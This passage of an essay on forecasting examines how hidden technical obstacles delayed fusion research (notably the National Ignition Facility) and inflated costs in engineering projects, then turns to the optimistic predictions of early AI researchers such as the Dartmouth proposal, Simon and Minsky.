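Defenders of the 1976 plan reply, fairly, that its dates depended on funding that never came. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 had guided the programme until recently, but that the need had become less urgent. The government cancelled one proposed machine in 1984 because it was too expensive and another in 1991. It left ITER, an international project to build a reactor-scale tokamak, in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. The planners had written that at the lowest level of funding a practical reactor might never be built, and what happened looks more like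 that schedule than the one for 1998. The 1998 date therefore can't be counted as a failed forecast in the way that Bhabha's 1975 date can.

Meade's best example of a lost opportunity is the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which the Department of Energy withdrew from its budget in 1989 because nobody could guarantee that it would ignite. He calculates from later knowledge that it would have ignited, with a Q of 35. The physicists lost the money partly because they were uncertain about obstacles, so lack of funding and technical uncertainty are not entirely separate explanations for the delay.

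More money might also have led to an expensive mistake. The reference schedule had work on the next major tokamak running from 1979 to 1985, so its designers would have begun before anyone knew that strong heating weakens confinement. They might have adapted in time, as the builders of the other large tokamaks did, or they might have had to rebuild the machine. Since nobody funded the plan, no one knows whether the plan's 1998 date was realistic.

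### The National Ignition Facility

Lack of money is a much weaker explanation for what happened at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in Livermore, California. NIF's builders finished the machine and it worked as intended, but the fuel did not behave as they had planned.

NIF's 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long and heat its inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a small capsule in the middle of the cylinder, and the recoil drives the shell and the frozen deuterium and tritium inside it towards the centre. If the implosion is fast, round and clean enough, fusion begins in a central hot spot. Ignition occurs when these reactions heat the surrounding fuel enough that it burns too.

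Physicists had underestimated the difficulty of laser fusion before. In the late 1960s, they estimated from idealised calculations that a laser would need to deliver about a thousand joules to break even. Experiments between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s revealed instabilities in the plasma and showed how evenly the laser had to heat the target. The requirement rose to around a million joules, which is why NIF is the size of a football stadium.

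#### What the designers expected

NIF's designers used much better simulations, which others had compared with experiments on smaller lasers and reportedly with underground nuclear tests. In December 2009, *The National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, 2009), by NIF's chief scientist, described a target that would produce about 5 × 10¹⁸ neutrons when it ignited. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases one neutron and 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the target would yield about 14 megajoules (MJ). The goal was to be able to ignite targets reliably by the end of 2012.

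The first tests were encouraging. At 0.5 MJ of laser energy, less than a third of what the campaign would eventually use, one capsule imploded into a pancake shape. The team made the next one round by slightly changing the wavelength of some of the beams, as simulations had predicted. Lindl did not expect the simulations to be exact, so his plan allowed for adjusting 14 laser settings and three target settings to make up for uncertainty in the physics. The plan depended on some combination of those settings being good enough.

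#### What they measured

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarises the findings of ten outside experts who reviewed the campaign for the Department of Energy in May 2012. The reviewers had only praise for the laser, the targets and the measuring instruments. Simulations had predicted that the designs would ignite or come close, but the best shots had reached only a tenth of the score needed for a yield of 1 MJ on the campaign's own measure of progress.

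| | What ignition required or the design assumed | What experiments showed by mid-2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the implosion | 370 km per second | severe mixing above 300 km per second |
| Shell left when mixing becomes a problem | 0.28 mg or less | 0.40 mg |
| Density of the compressed fuel, measured through its thickness | the full requirement | 85% of it |
| Peak pressure | the full requirement | a third to a half of it |

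Mixing was especially damaging because material from the shell that gets into the fuel radiates heat away and cools the hot spot. The designers had wanted to burn away most of the shell, because a lighter capsule moves faster, but a thin shell breaks up more easily. Nuclear News' *What's next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013) explains that the designers had used models in which they could keep mixing to a minimum, but experiments showed much more.

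The X-rays also pushed the capsule less effectively than expected. Modellers had to correct the X-ray drive by up to 60% to match the capsule's measured motion, though better data on the shell material later reduced the correction to about 20%. The compressed fuel was also not round. Neutron measurements suggested that it was thicker at the poles, and reviewers suspected several causes, including the tube that fills the capsule, which is only a hundredth of a millimetre wide.

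The designers had known about mixing, uneven compression and weak X-ray drive, but had not realized how soon these would become serious. They had believed these obstacles were solved, based on calculations for conditions that no laser had produced before.

The reviewers thought ignition in 2012 was "highly unlikely". Their main concern was the simulations, since a simulation that wrongly predicts ignition is a poor guide to what to try next. Some wondered whether the laser had enough energy to ignite any capsule, while several others hoped for ignition within a few years. *Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix* reports that the campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition, after nearly three dozen attempts.

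The National Ignition Campaign is the clearest case of experiments finding obstacles that experts had missed in their calculations. The experts were among the best in the world, had spent years looking, and had written down their predictions before the test. The campaign also shows how easily a model can be made to fit results afterwards. *A High-Resolution Integrated Model of the National Ignition Campaign Cryogenic Layered Experiments* describes a detailed simulation of shots from June 2011, in which the modellers changed the simulated laser power until the calculated speeds and timings matched the measured ones. Matching results this way can help explain a failure, but it is weak evidence that the model will predict the next shot.

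#### How ignition came

After the campaign, researchers first strengthened the early part of the laser pulse, which kept the capsule's surface more stable but made the fuel harder to compress. *Hydrodynamic instabilities and mix studies on NIF* reports that this greatly reduced mixing, and that two shots produced more than half the neutrons expected from an idealised simulation. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) describes how accounting for newly identified effects then brought simulations much closer to experiments.

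Progress was uneven. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported that a shot in August 2021 released more than 1.3 MJ, 25 times the record from 2018 and eight times the yield from earlier that year. Ignition came on 5 December 2022, ten years after the date in Lindl's plan, when a capsule released 3.15 MJ from the 2.05 MJ that the laser delivered to the target. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) attributes the progress to better models, instruments and capsules, more efficient use of the X-rays, and an increase in the laser's energy.

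Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that NIF's highest yield to date is 8.6 MJ, from a shot on 7 April 2025 in which the laser delivered 2.08 MJ. An earlier shot with the same improved design released 5 MJ, and the laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and better control of the laser. The record is well below the 14 MJ that Lindl expected in 2009 from a less powerful laser, and far below the roughly 300 MJ that NIF's laser takes from the grid for each shot.

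### How accurate have fusion forecasts been?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) concluded in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* that scientists' estimates of the time left until fusion power have shortened, contrary to the joke that it is always thirty years away. They fitted a curve to 45 statements about its arrival, published between 1986 and 2022. On that curve, scientists' expected wait for the first fusion electricity fell from 28.3 years in about 2003 to 17.8 years by 2023.

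This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Takeda and colleagues did not check the forecasts against what happened, and several of the 45 statements they counted as forecasts are versions of the joke itself. A straight line through the data shows no statistically significant trend. The curve fits better, but it shows expectations worsening until the 2000s and then improving, so it reflects optimism in the field at least as much as distance from the goal.

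Some of the dates in their table have now passed. An author in 1989 put fusion energy 10 or 20 years away. In 2005 Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. A 2016 article said that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years off. All three dates were too early. Other forecasts, such as a 2000 estimate of "at least 25 years", have held up, though a forecast that gives only a minimum is hard to get wrong.

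A writer in Physics Today with 60 years in the field recalls that when fusion research was 10 years old, researchers expected a reactor in another 10 years, and that after 20 years they expected one in another 20. Someone who knew only how long people had been trying would get the same forecasts from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software. Fusion researchers know much more, including that they now routinely reach the necessary temperatures, but their forecasts have not been much better than the formula's.

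### The position in late 2026

*National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) lists new ways debris damages NIF's final lenses and other optics. Brunton, NIF's director, has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. He says his team understands the damage and has demonstrated solutions, and he partly blames late funding for maintenance. If funded, an upgrade in 2032 should raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and the yield above 30 MJ. A laser fusion power station would need far more efficient lasers that fire several times a second.

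ITER, under construction in southern France, is the largest public fusion project. In 2009 Meade listed 2018 as the date for its first plasma and wondered whether its first use of deuterium and tritium would slip from 2022 to 2027. In 2024 the project's managers moved the first use of these fuels to 2039. Among other problems, the builders had found that cooling pipes were cracked and that sections of the reactor vessel did not fit together properly. According to Meade, a demonstration plant would then have to exceed ITER's performance by factors of 2.5 to 10 on various measures. Its designers would have to keep the plasma going with little outside power, prevent it from suddenly collapsing, and find walls that last under intense heat.

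Private companies hope to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, said in 2021 that its SPARC tokamak would show net energy by 2025, but it was still building the machine at the end of 2025. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in Albuquerque in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). Inertia, a company in Livermore, is trying to commercialize NIF's method (ABC7 San Francisco, *World's 1st fusion factory in Livermore aims to be clean energy source*, 2026).

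Some of the companies' records are far below what a reactor needs. In October General Fusion, a Canadian company, heated a plasma to about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). T-3 reached roughly that temperature in 1969, although General Fusion's method is different and may be cheaper. Proctor's *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (2026) reports that another company, Fuse, produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot. NIF's record shot produced about two million times as many. Companies at this stage have had little chance to discover the obstacles that appear in a plasma close to ignition.

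### Obstacles that begin at the next scale

Even a careful search can't reveal an obstacle outside its reach. Suppose a reactor might face two obstacles, one that shows up in a small machine and another that appears only at full size. Each independently has a probability of 0.5, so the chance that neither exists is 0.25. Engineers run a small machine that would reveal the first obstacle nine times out of ten if it existed, and nothing goes wrong. The probability of the first obstacle falls to 0.09, but the second stays at 0.5, so the chance that neither exists rises only to 0.45. An investor who thinks the test covered both obstacles equally well will put that chance at 0.83.

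Small machines still help, because they test the theory that engineers use to predict how larger ones will behave. If a theory has made accurate predictions through several increases in scale, finding no problems at one scale is some evidence about the next. That evidence can mislead when a new effect becomes dominant, as happened when physicists increased the heating in 1981 and when they drove NIF's capsules past 300 kilometres a second. Earlier tests had not shown the theory to be wrong about the new effect, so physicists could not have foreseen the failure from the theory's record.

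More powerful machines can also reveal good surprises. H-mode appears only above a certain heating power, so a physicist extrapolating from weaker machines would have been too pessimistic. In the 1970s, theorists predicted that an instability involving trapped particles would stop tokamaks from getting hot enough. When physicists reached the relevant conditions in 1978, the instability turned out to be much less of a threat.

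Fusion researchers overcame most of the obstacles they discovered by building machines. They controlled the worst early instabilities, confined plasma better than Bohm's formula predicted, recovered much of the confinement lost to strong heating, and ignited a capsule. Someone who argued in 1955 that physicists would overcome whatever they ran into would have been right about a great deal, but could not have said when it would happen. Researchers took about a year to find a way round the loss of confinement, and ten years to find a way round NIF's problems.

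Engineers have not yet overcome the obstacle that Teller named in 1958. They have irradiated candidate materials in fission reactors and with particle beams, but no fusion machine has yet produced enough neutrons for long enough to show how a reactor's walls will hold up over years of use.

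## Engineering projects: what hidden obstacles do to cost and dates

Fusion researchers still don't know whether their machines can become power stations, but most engineering projects aim at something engineers are fairly sure they can build. Surprises usually make these projects late or expensive without stopping them. How late and how expensive depends largely on how much of the project is new.

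### Forty-four chemical plants

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government wanted to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, but the estimated cost of the plants kept rising much faster than inflation. The Department of Energy asked the American research organisation RAND to find out why. Companies had finished very few such plants, so Merrow, Phillips and Myers examined 44 comparable chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981). They used records from 34 companies, which RAND had told not to pick a plant just because it had gone over budget or worked badly. About four fifths of the plants included at least one process step that nobody had used commercially before.

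Planners normally attach a range to a cost estimate and narrow it as the design becomes more detailed. They expect to be too high about as often as too low, but the records did not match that expectation.

| When the company made the estimate | Range planners expected, as a share of final cost | Average estimate, as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| During early research | 60–140% | 49% |
| After defining the project | 80–120% | 78% |
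| Partway through engineering | 90–110% | 83% |
| With engineering almost complete | 95–105% | 93% |

People in the industry tended to blame inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and owners who changed their minds about what to build. Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of all these before calculating the averages in the table, and found that these causes together explained only about a quarter of the shortfall. They had expected new regulations to be a major cause, and admit they "were almost completely wrong".

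Most of the shortfall came from problems inside the plants. Designers usually set aside extra money for the parts they know to be uncertain, but even thorough designers miss other problems, such as an impurity that builds up or a liquid that corrodes a pipe. Fixing such a problem nearly always adds to the cost, because the plant needs a unit to remove the impurity or a more expensive alloy. Afterwards the problem often seems obvious, and someone may turn out to have described it years before.

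#### What predicted the overruns

Three things did most to predict how far an estimate would fall short: the share of the cost that went on unproven technology, how well the company had defined the project, and how complex the plant was. A well-defined project has a real site, with data on its soil and water, and a largely finished design. Merrow and colleagues fitted this formula to 106 estimates for 40 of the plants:

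estimate ÷ final cost = 1.12 − 0.003N − 0.021I − 0.011S + 0.0011C − 0.04D

N is the percentage of the cost in unproven technology, I is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with impurities during development, and S is the number of process steps. C is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land, that the estimate included. D runs from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for one with no site and no engineering. The coefficient of D rises from 0.04 to 0.064 while the process is still in research, so poor project definition does more harm when the technology is new.

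Suppose a company estimates that a six-step plant will cost $100 million, and the estimate covers one of the three items. If all the technology is proven, there has been no trouble with impurities, and the project is well defined (D = 3), the formula gives a final cost of about $103 million. If the project is equally well defined but half the cost comes from unproven technology and impurities have been a serious problem (I = 4), the formula gives $136 million. If that second process is also still in research and the company has hardly defined the project (D = 7), the final cost is $243 million.

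The formula accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, but that figure probably overstates how good the formula is. Merrow and colleagues had about 400 facts about each plant to choose from and fitted the formula to only 40 plants, and the engineers who scored the trouble with impurities already knew how their plants had turned out. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact coefficients, and Merrow and colleagues advise caution in using the formula for prediction.

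Anyone who compares technologies by their estimated costs will therefore tend to favour the one people know least about. In the example, a company with a proven process costing $150 million would reject it for a new one estimated at $100 million, and end up paying $243 million. A technology can seem both cheap and nearly free of obstacles because nobody has yet worked out the details.

#### Plants that didn't work properly

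Planners usually assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity once it was running steadily. In the second half of their first year, the plants averaged 72%, and almost a quarter produced less than half of their design capacity. Such shortfalls can make a plant that looked profitable on paper lose money. RAND calculated that a shale oil plant that could make a good profit selling at under $40 a barrel would need more than $60 if it ran at half capacity.

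The number of new steps was among the best predictors of performance. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, and the others averaged 66%. Each new step lowered performance by about ten percentage points, but extra proven steps made no measurable difference. Plants also did worse if their designers had calculated the flows of heat and material from theory instead of taking them from earlier plants, or if they handled solids, which engineers understood less well than liquids and gases.

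Small pilot plants did not seem to help, though many companies had incomplete records of them. Merrow and colleagues conclude that a demonstration should at least use equipment the same size as the commercial plant's. A pilot plant with smaller equipment, like a small fusion machine, cannot reveal problems that appear only at larger scale.

Estimates had not improved over the 12 years or so that the records covered. Many companies didn't keep the data they would have needed to learn from, and those that investigated a failure usually found a specific cause and concluded that it wouldn't happen again. Managers sometimes sent an estimate back because it was too high. The estimators then cut the allowance for surprises, and the new figure was usually even further from the truth. (RAND left these estimates out of its analysis.)

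### How much large projects overrun

The RAND sample is small and more than forty years old, but later records show overruns in almost every kind of large project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. The comparison excludes inflation and uses the estimate made at the final decision to build, when planners should already have found most of the problems they will find on paper.

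| Type of project | Average overrun | Projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

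These figures may be too low, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues used only projects with good written records, and organisations that keep good records tend to manage projects better. The table also includes only projects with a final cost, so it omits those cancelled after meeting a fatal obstacle.

An average overrun can hide most of the risk. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that the 18% of IT projects that run more than 50% over budget do so by an average of 447%. If that figure also holds for the IT projects in the table, those projects account for the entire average overrun of 73%, and the other 82% must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who has run five IT projects without trouble has therefore learned little about the risk in the sixth.

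Flyvbjerg and colleagues also measured how quickly very large overruns become rarer. For solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, a final cost twice as large relative to the budget is about six times less likely. For all other projects together, it is only half as likely. Taken literally, this second pattern has no finite average, because larger samples would keep including overruns big enough to raise it. In practice, costs are limited because funders eventually stop paying. More than half of the projects in the second group are in IT, and *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only one of the 23 project types where the chance of very large overruns falls this slowly. The second pattern may therefore reflect software projects more than dams or railways.

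#### Why solar farms rarely overrun

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think solar and wind projects do well because they repeat a standard unit. A solar farm contains many thousands of identical cells. If the cell has a fault, engineers will probably find it in a factory long before anyone builds the farm, and a single fix will correct every later copy. A nuclear power station is usually designed for a particular site, so builders discover new problems with each one.

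Repetition can also make things cheaper. In the 1930s the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labour needed for the next aircraft by a fifth. The price of solar panels has also fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of production, but the cost of nuclear plants has generally risen as companies have built more of them.

This explanation fits RAND's finding that proven steps hardly ever failed, but the new data are a weak test of it. There is no accepted measure of how standardised a project is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed the four types with the smallest overruns as standardised after seeing the results, then showed that these overran less than the rest. Solar farms are also quick to build, which leaves less time for things to go wrong. According to Laura Hurley, a separate study of 662 energy projects, led by Benjamin Sovacool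 and Hanee Ryu of Boston University, also found that solar and transmission did best and nuclear power worst. That supports the ranking but doesn't show what causes it.

Repeating the same kind of project doesn't prevent overruns if different people do it each time. Olympic organisers have been building stadiums and athletes' villages for more than a century, yet all 23 Games since 1960 with usable data went over budget, by an average of 159%, according to *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026). Most host cities are staging the Games for the first time. The opening date is also fixed, so organisers can't delay it to limit costs when a problem arises, as other large projects can. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* points out that they have to spend more money instead. Montreal took 30 years to pay off its debt from the 1976 Games.

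### Forecasting from similar projects

Planners can use these records in reference-class forecasting, where they assume that their project will do about as well as similar past projects. If a government estimates that a railway will cost $1 billion, planners using the table would expect it to cost about $1.39 billion, with a 27% chance of more than $1.5 billion. They don't need to know what will go wrong, because the figures already include the effects of whatever surprised the builders of earlier railways. Such forecasts therefore include a share of the unknown unknowns, according to a review by the Lowy Institute.

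The method was slow to catch on. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) dates its first use to 2004, for a mass transit project in Scotland. One reason may be that managers think no other project is like theirs. The researchers asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their projects were from 1 to 10, and each extra point was associated with an overrun about five percentage points larger. Yet for all 59 projects that scored 7 or more, they found a similar one in the same company or industry. One manager gave the top score to standard warehouse software that his company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places, because this was the first installation in the Czech Republic.

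*The Uniqueness Trap* concludes that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because it stops managers from learning from other projects. This is plausible, but managers of troubled projects may also be quicker to call them unique.

Choosing the set of past projects is harder when the technology is new. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) recommends the method for fusion but calls the lack of any past fusion power stations the central difficulty. A partial solution is to use figures from an easier kind of project as a minimum. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power stations, which no country had done on that scale. He used Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming that nuclear work would be riskier. Someone estimating the cost of the first fusion power station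 could do the same with ordinary nuclear plants, which on average cost more than twice their budgets.

### From hidden obstacles to delay

A company can also estimate its delay from the number of obstacles it expects. Suppose the designers of a new reactor expect 1.5 hidden obstacles on average, and each will take two years to overcome, one after another. The expected delay is 1.5 × 2, or three years.

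Outcomes vary widely around that average. The table gives the probability of each delay under two assumptions. In the first, the number of obstacles follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. In the second, the company is also unsure how difficult the field is, so 1.5 is only the average of its guesses at the mean.

| Obstacles | Delay | Difficulty known | Difficulty uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
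| 0 | none | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 years | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4 years | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6 years | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4 or more | 8 years or more | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The average delay is three years whether the difficulty is known or uncertain. If it is known, the most likely delay is two years, and a few bad cases pull the average up. If it is uncertain, the most likely outcome is no delay. The company would then often be right to say that it faced no obstacles, but it would still have a 13% chance of being at least eight years late.

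In the same model, the chance of reaching the goal eventually can be much higher than the chance of reaching it soon. If each hidden obstacle has a 10% chance of being impossible to overcome, and the difficulty is known, the company has an 86% chance of succeeding eventually but only a 22% chance of finishing on time. An engineer who is confident that the company will succeed should therefore still expect it to miss its date.

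Money can shorten the delay if engineers can tackle several obstacles at once. If they could start on all of them on the first day, the expected delay would fall to about a year and a half. But they can't start on an obstacle that stays hidden until they solve another one. Hurrying the early stages can also add to the delay. Companies had rushed the start of several of the RAND plants with the longest delays.

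Real delays also have more causes than the model includes. *Why Schedules Slip*, a thesis on 22 large US Air Force programmes between 1981 and 1994, lists 549 reasons for schedule problems, an average of about 25 per programme. In the Boston University data, the average energy project finished almost two years late.

### Two surprises that didn't stop the project

Some projects have met an obstacle that looked fatal and still finished quickly. In 1944 the physicists designing the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos planned a plutonium bomb in which a gun would fire one piece of the metal into another. They had tested only tiny samples of plutonium made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In April, Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more neutrons. In a reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240,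 whose atoms often split on their own. No gun could bring the two pieces together fast enough to keep the stray neutrons from starting the chain reaction early, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect.

The chemist Glenn Seaborg had raised the possibility in 1943, but nobody could check it until a reactor had made enough plutonium. By then the government was building large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to produce more.

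In July 1944 the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun and moved most of the laboratory to implosion, a much faster method in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it goes off. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had been working on implosion since 1943, so the laboratory didn't have to start from nothing. Physicists tested the method repeatedly on other metals, using X-rays and radioactive sources to see how evenly each ball collapsed. They exploded the first plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, almost exactly a year after the change of plan. The gun still worked for uranium, so the project would have had one kind of bomb even if implosion had failed.

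The second surprise came in the F-1, the engine that would launch the Apollo astronauts. It was far more powerful than any earlier American engine. Smaller engines had suffered from combustion instability, in which pressure waves build up in the burning gas, but in the F-1 the waves could tear the engine apart in a fraction of a second. They destroyed one on the test stand in June 1962, when NASA had little more than seven years left to meet President Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing.

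The engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent the waves. At first they couldn't test a remedy reliably either, because an engine might run smoothly several times and blow up on the next run. So they began setting off small bombs inside the running engine. If the resulting waves died away, the design was stable. Each test was now much more likely to expose an unstable design, so the engineers could try one arrangement of fuel injectors and metal baffles after another. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had an engine in which the waves died away within a tenth of a second. Sixty-five F-1s flew on 13 Saturn V rockets between 1967 and 1973, and none suffered from the instability.

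Each obstacle ruled out one design but left the goal achievable. Los Alamos could turn to implosion, and the F-1 engineers could try many other injectors. Physicists knew that enough plutonium, brought together quickly, would explode, and engineers knew that kerosene and oxygen could lift a rocket. Both projects also had plenty of money and could test a new idea within days or weeks.

People remember these two projects because they succeeded, so although they show that a well-funded, well-organised project can survive such a surprise, they don't show how often that happens.

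### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent 15 years and about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have stayed in the air for days without refuelling. In 1948 a panel of experts judged that nuclear flight was probably achievable and would take about 15 years and at least a billion dollars. When Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, he called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote".

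The programme had some of the same advantages as the atomic bomb and the F-1. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney each worked on a different way of carrying heat from the reactor to the engines. Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on the ground using heat from a reactor. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber flew 47 times with a working reactor on board, though the reactor didn't power it.

The main obstacle had been known from the start. A reactor gives off deadly radiation, and a shield thick enough to protect the crew is extremely heavy. Designers could save weight by making the reactor smaller, but to give the same power it then had to run hotter than the available materials could bear for long. Having two routes helped less than it seemed to, because both needed a light shield and a small, very hot reactor. Each reactor also took years to design and build, so engineers had few chances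 to learn from their mistakes.

Meanwhile, the Air Force needed the aircraft less and less, since ordinary bombers could refuel in the air and long-range missiles were nearly ready. An obstacle that only delays a programme can still end it, because the delay gives customers more time to find an alternative.

### Does it help not to know?

Some of these projects might never have begun if their planners had known what obstacles they would meet. The economist Albert Hirschman thought such ignorance was often useful for that reason. His *Development Projects Observed* (1967) discusses eleven projects that the World Bank helped pay for. One was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to pulp the bamboo growing nearby. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every few decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere in the country and began looking for other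 plants to use.

Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve problems, so the two mistakes roughly cancel. Planners who foresaw only the difficulties would turn down projects they could have completed. He called the mechanism the Hiding Hand because it hides the difficulties until it is too late to turn back. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2016) summarizes it as a mechanism that "makes the risk-averter take risks".

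Flyvbjerg and Sunstein describe an evil twin of the Hiding Hand, in which planners overlook high costs and no unexpected benefits make up for them. They studied far more projects than Hirschman had and concluded that his pattern was a special case. Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester found that, on average, every type of project they studied cost more and delivered less than planners had forecast, as Conversable Economist (2021) describes. The types with the largest overruns also tended to have the largest shortfalls in benefits. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg (2016) argues that Hirschman's eleven projects were too few to support such a broad principle, and accuses him of misrepresenting his findings.

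Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, replied in 2018 that Hirschman was writing about how people respond to trouble during a project, which a comparison of forecasts with results doesn't measure. Flyvbjerg, replying to his critics, accepted that the benefits outgrow the costs in about a fifth of projects, but said Hirschman had presented this as typical.

Flyvbjerg's evidence is strong against the claim that surprises usually balance out, but weaker against the claim that ignorance gets good projects started. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits, and it ends up costing $140 million and bringing $180 million. Both surprises were bad, so the dam counts against Hirschman, but it was still worth building. If cautious officials would have rejected it at $140 million, their ignorance did some good. But the same percentage errors would turn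 a dam with expected benefits of $120 million into a loss of $32 million. Whether ignorance helps overall depends on how many projects of each kind there are, and on how many good ones officials would reject if they knew the true costs and benefits. Records of finished projects can't settle this, because they leave out projects that were never started.

Hirschman's argument is also about whether to start a project, and it gives no reason to trust a completion date. In his best cases, people succeeded because they found a way round unexpected trouble, which takes time no one had scheduled.

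## Early AI forecasts, and obstacles that proved unreal

The founders of artificial intelligence also expected to overcome any obstacles they met, and some predicted how long it would take. Their forecasts are among the best-known failures of the no-obstacles argument. Sceptics of the period often made the opposite mistake and named obstacles that turned out not to matter.

### What the optimists had seen

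In August 1955, four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a summer.

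The Dartmouth proposal also said that the main obstacle was that people couldn't yet write programs that made full use of the computers they had. It granted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The IBM 701, which one of the proposal's four authors had helped design, had about nine kilobytes of memory.

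Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think the 1955 Dartmouth proposal's forecast of a significant advance in AI within a summer was probably the most reliable estimate available at the time. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, who wrote the proposal, had built computers or founded new branches of mathematics, and were used to reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people had managed before, and people had little reason to suspect that reading an English sentence would be harder.

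Two years later Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet in Pittsburgh, which he and Allen Newell had written together. As published in Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, it contained four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition."
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
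3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value."
4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs.

Simon and Newell had good reasons to be excited. Their early successes included a chess program, the General Problem Solver and the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic (National Academy of Sciences, *Allen Newell*, 2024). But they admitted in the speech that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), and they had little evidence of how their methods would do on harder ones. One chess expert who had read about the chess program recalled laughing at the first prediction "because I knew too much about chess" (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*).

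A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years later than forecast. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years, though mathematicians could disagree about its importance. Most theories in psychology are still not computer programs.

Simon's most famous forecast, made in 1960 but usually quoted from a 1965 book, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant fully general AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But he meant comparative advantage, the principle that people will specialise in the work where they are least outmatched, even if machines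 are better at everything. So the context qualifies his forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines' abilities.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another organizer of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He had seen programs play games, learn to play them better, handle abstract mathematics and deal with some ordinary language. Each worked in a narrow area, using knowledge its programmers had supplied, and nobody had yet combined all these abilities in one program.

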